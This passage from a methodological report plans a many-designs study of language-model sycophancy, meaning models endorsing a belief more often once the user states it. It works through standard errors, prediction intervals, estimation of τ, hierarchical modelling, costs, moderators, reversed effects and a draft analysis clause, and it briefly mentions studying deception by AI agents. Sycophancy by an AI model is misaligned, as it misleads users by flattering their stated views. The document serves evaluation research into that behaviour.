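| 40 designs, 8 models | 0.133 | 0.080 |
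| 20 designs, 16 models | 0.135 | 0.112 |
| 60 designs, 10 models | 0.115 | 0.065 |

Doubling the number of designs reduces the standard error much more if the models are a fixed list than if they are a sample. With a sample of eight models, the choice of models soon becomes the main source of uncertainty, and no number of designs could bring the standard error below 0.106. Doubling the number of models hardly reduces the standard error for a fixed list, though the results then cover more models.

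Asking each question more times barely reduces the standard error, whether or not the models are treated as a sample. If they are, the earlier figures for variation between questions and between answers give a standard error of 0.157 for 100 questions asked once each, and 0.156 for the same questions asked five times each.

With 20 designs and 8 models, asking each of 100 questions five times in each of two conditions produces 160,000 answers. Asking each question once would allow 100 designs for the same number of answers. With models fixed, that would reduce the standard error from about 0.115 to 0.052. Like the earlier calculation for sixty designs, this supports asking each question once. The coordinators will still learn how much answers vary, because they ask every model the same 400 questions each day.

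### Where the next design is likely to fall

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated the average effect. Someone planning a new sycophancy test needs a prediction interval, the range in which a new, comparable design's true effect should fall:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is about 2.1 with 20 designs. If the average effect is 0.6 in log odds, τ is 0.5 and SE is 0.155, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.7. If a model endorses a belief 40% of the time when the user says nothing, the average effect would raise that rate to 55%, but the true effect in a new design could put it between 29% and 78%.

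More designs would narrow the confidence interval but hardly change the prediction interval, because τ measures how much the true effect varies between designs, and adding designs doesn't reduce that variation. The prediction interval is for the effect of a new design on the average model. The effect of a new design on one new model could be anywhere from −0.7 to 1.9, because effects also vary between models and each model can respond differently to a given design.

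The interval is only as good as the estimate of τ. If true effects are normally distributed and sampling error is negligible, the relative error of τ with *k* designs is about

1/√(2(k − 1))

This formula gives 19% for 15 designs, 16% for 20, 11% for 45 and 9% for 60. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. Huber and colleagues' 45 designs gave a τ of 0.169, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.140 to 0.254. For the variation between ten models, the same formula gives 24%, assuming the models are independent, so the study will measure differences between designs much more precisely than differences between models.

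Estimates of τ are also biased upward when the true value is small, because the usual methods replace negative estimates with zero. Hung dealt with a similar problem by simulating 200 studies in which the prompt format had no effect. The measure of how much preferences depended on the format still averaged 0.278 in these simulations, compared with 0.876 in the real data. Coordinators should run their analysis on simulated results with a τ of zero before collecting any data, to learn what it produces when all the designs agree.

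### Fitting everything at once

Researchers can estimate all these terms together with a hierarchical model, which treats answers as grouped by question, questions by design, and so on. For the running example, it could be

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s × (μ + Dᵢ + Mⱼ + (DM)ᵢⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability that a model endorses the belief in a particular question, *a* is its log odds of doing so when the user doesn't state the belief, and *s* is 1 if the user states it and 0 if not. A fuller version would let the effect of the user's statement vary between questions.

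The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian version that works directly on individual answers. It uses partial pooling, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average of similar ones. If a model gives very few usable answers to one design, its estimate for that design draws on its results in other designs and on how other models did in the same design.

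Hung's analysis needed a score in every cell. Only 158 of the 3,000 cells lacked one, but Hung had to drop three of the eight models to get a complete table. Partial pooling with a hierarchical model could have kept all eight. It would not have solved the problem that refusals are informative, which is why the running example counts them as not endorsing the belief.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods for quantifying uncertainty and found that methods ignoring the grouping in the data could suggest false differences between models. In tests of AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as estimates from a resampling method that also accounted for the grouping.

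Bayesian models require researchers to state in advance how large they think each kind of variation could be. With sixty designs, these assumptions should hardly affect the estimate of τ, but with ten models they may well affect the estimate of variation between models. Hierarchical models are also hard for outsiders to check. The coordinators should therefore run the simplest possible analysis as well, which averages each design's effect over the ten models and puts the sixty averages into an ordinary random-effects model. If the two methods disagree noticeably about the average effect or τ, something is probably wrong with one of them.

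### What the answers would cost

The cost of the smaller study depends on the length of the answers and the price per token. Prices differ between models and change often, so the coordinators will need to use current rates. If an average answer uses 500 input tokens at $2 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million, each answer costs 1.1 cents, and 160,000 answers cost about $1,800. Scoring by a judge model might add $400. If the models wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total would be over $16,000.

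The clauses so far commit the full study to a lot more than this.

| Run | Answers |
|---|---|
| 60 designs on 10 models, in three versions | 360,000 |
| 30 designs on the broader question | 120,000 |
| 40 designs written by AI agents | 240,000 |
| Reworded statements | 120,000 |
| Teams' preferred settings, on 5 models | 120,000 |
| Revised designs, on 5 models | 120,000 |
| 60 designs on one new model | 36,000 |
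| Daily check questions | 28,000 |
| Total | 1,144,000 |

At the same assumed prices, this would cost about $15,000, including scoring by one judge. Time shouldn't be a problem either. Hung collected 11,528 answers from eight models in 102 minutes, and at that rate the whole list would take a week.

People's time will probably cost more than running the models. If every design needs judgement to score, the admission rules require two raters to label 100 answers for each of sixty designs. That is 12,000 labels, or 200 hours at a minute each, not counting the time spent recruiting teams and checking prompts. If money runs short, the coordinators should cut the extra runs before they cut the number of designs.

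Studies of AI agents can be much more expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $100 a run, a study with only 20 designs and 8 models would cost $3.2 million if each design ran 100 tasks once in each of two conditions. A many-designs study of deception by agents would therefore need far fewer tasks per design.

### Explaining why designs disagree

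The coordinators label each design with moderators, which are features, such as answer format, that might explain why some designs have larger effects. Fixing the moderators in advance matters because, with dozens of possible features, at least one will probably correlate with effect size by chance.

Even planned comparisons will miss many real differences between designs. In the study with 20 designs, a feature that splits them evenly would need to change the effect by about 0.63 in log odds, as much as the average effect, to give 80% power at the 5% level. With sixty designs, the running example can detect a difference of about 7 points, or about 9 points after correcting for testing six labels. A feature that makes a difference of 7 points accounts for roughly a fifth of τ² when τ is 8 points. The study could therefore easily miss several features that each explain a tenth of the disagreement,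 so a non-significant result for a label is weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

Changing one feature within existing designs, as Huber and colleagues suggest, would be more informative. Suppose making the user sound more certain changes the effect by an amount that varies between designs with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test on 20 designs would have 80% power to detect an average change of a little over 3 points, because each design is compared with its own original version. The labels can suggest which feature to change.

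### When some designs point the other way

If the average effect is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, both in log odds, about 12% of designs have a negative true effect. Two or three reversals among 20 designs would therefore be unsurprising and wouldn't show that the teams had made mistakes.

The coordinators should first find out whether a reversal comes from the design itself or from its interaction with particular models. An average effect of −5 points could mean that all ten models moved about 5 points away from the user's belief, or that one moved 50 points and the rest didn't move. The coordinators should then rerun the design with new questions and have people check a sample of the scores. They must do the same for an equal number of designs with the largest positive effects, because checking only the surprising results for errors would make the designs seem to agree more than they do.

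If the reversals remain after these checks, the conclusion depends on both the confidence interval and the prediction interval. With an average effect of 10 points, a τ of 8 and sixty designs, the confidence interval is well above zero, but the prediction interval runs from about −6 to 26 points. The coordinators could then say that stating a belief makes these models endorse it more often on average, but not that any reasonable test would show this. The stronger claim would require the whole prediction interval to be above zero.

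An average near zero is easy to misread because its meaning depends on τ. If τ is also small, stating a belief makes little difference however researchers test it. If τ is 8 points, about half of all designs have true effects of more than 5 points, but the positive and negative effects cancel out in the average, so "models are not sycophantic" would be a poor summary.

The effects may also form two clusters, for example if designs in which the user speaks before the model answers produce different effects from those in which the user speaks afterwards. The prediction interval assumes a single bell-shaped distribution, so it would then include middle values that few designs produce. Publishing all sixty effects lets readers see any such clusters.

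The analysis clause would read:

The main result will be the average effect in percentage points across all designs and the ten models, with every design and every model counting equally. Coordinators will estimate it by fitting a hierarchical model to individual answers in log odds, with random effects for designs and questions and fixed effects for models. They will report a 95% confidence interval for the average, τ with an interval, a 95% prediction interval for a new design, each model's average effect, and the size of the interaction between designs and models. They will not use I² to judge how much designs differ. Before data collection, they will test the code on simulated results, including some in which τ is zero. They will repeat the analysis with an ordinary random-effects model of the design averages, with each team's own analysis, with two other judge models, and without cells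 where endorsement is below 5% or above 95% when the user does not state the belief. They will test each registered label separately, divide the 5% significance level by the number of labels, and call all other comparisons exploratory. They will rerun every design whose effect is significantly in the opposite direction to the average, and an equal number with the largest effects in the same direction, using new questions and human checks of the scores. They will say that the effect holds across designs only if the prediction interval excludes zero. If only the confidence interval excludes zero, they will say that the effect holds on average but may be absent or reversed in a new design. If neither does, they will report the average and τ together, and will say there is no effect only if both are below 2 points. They will publish the effect of every design on every model.
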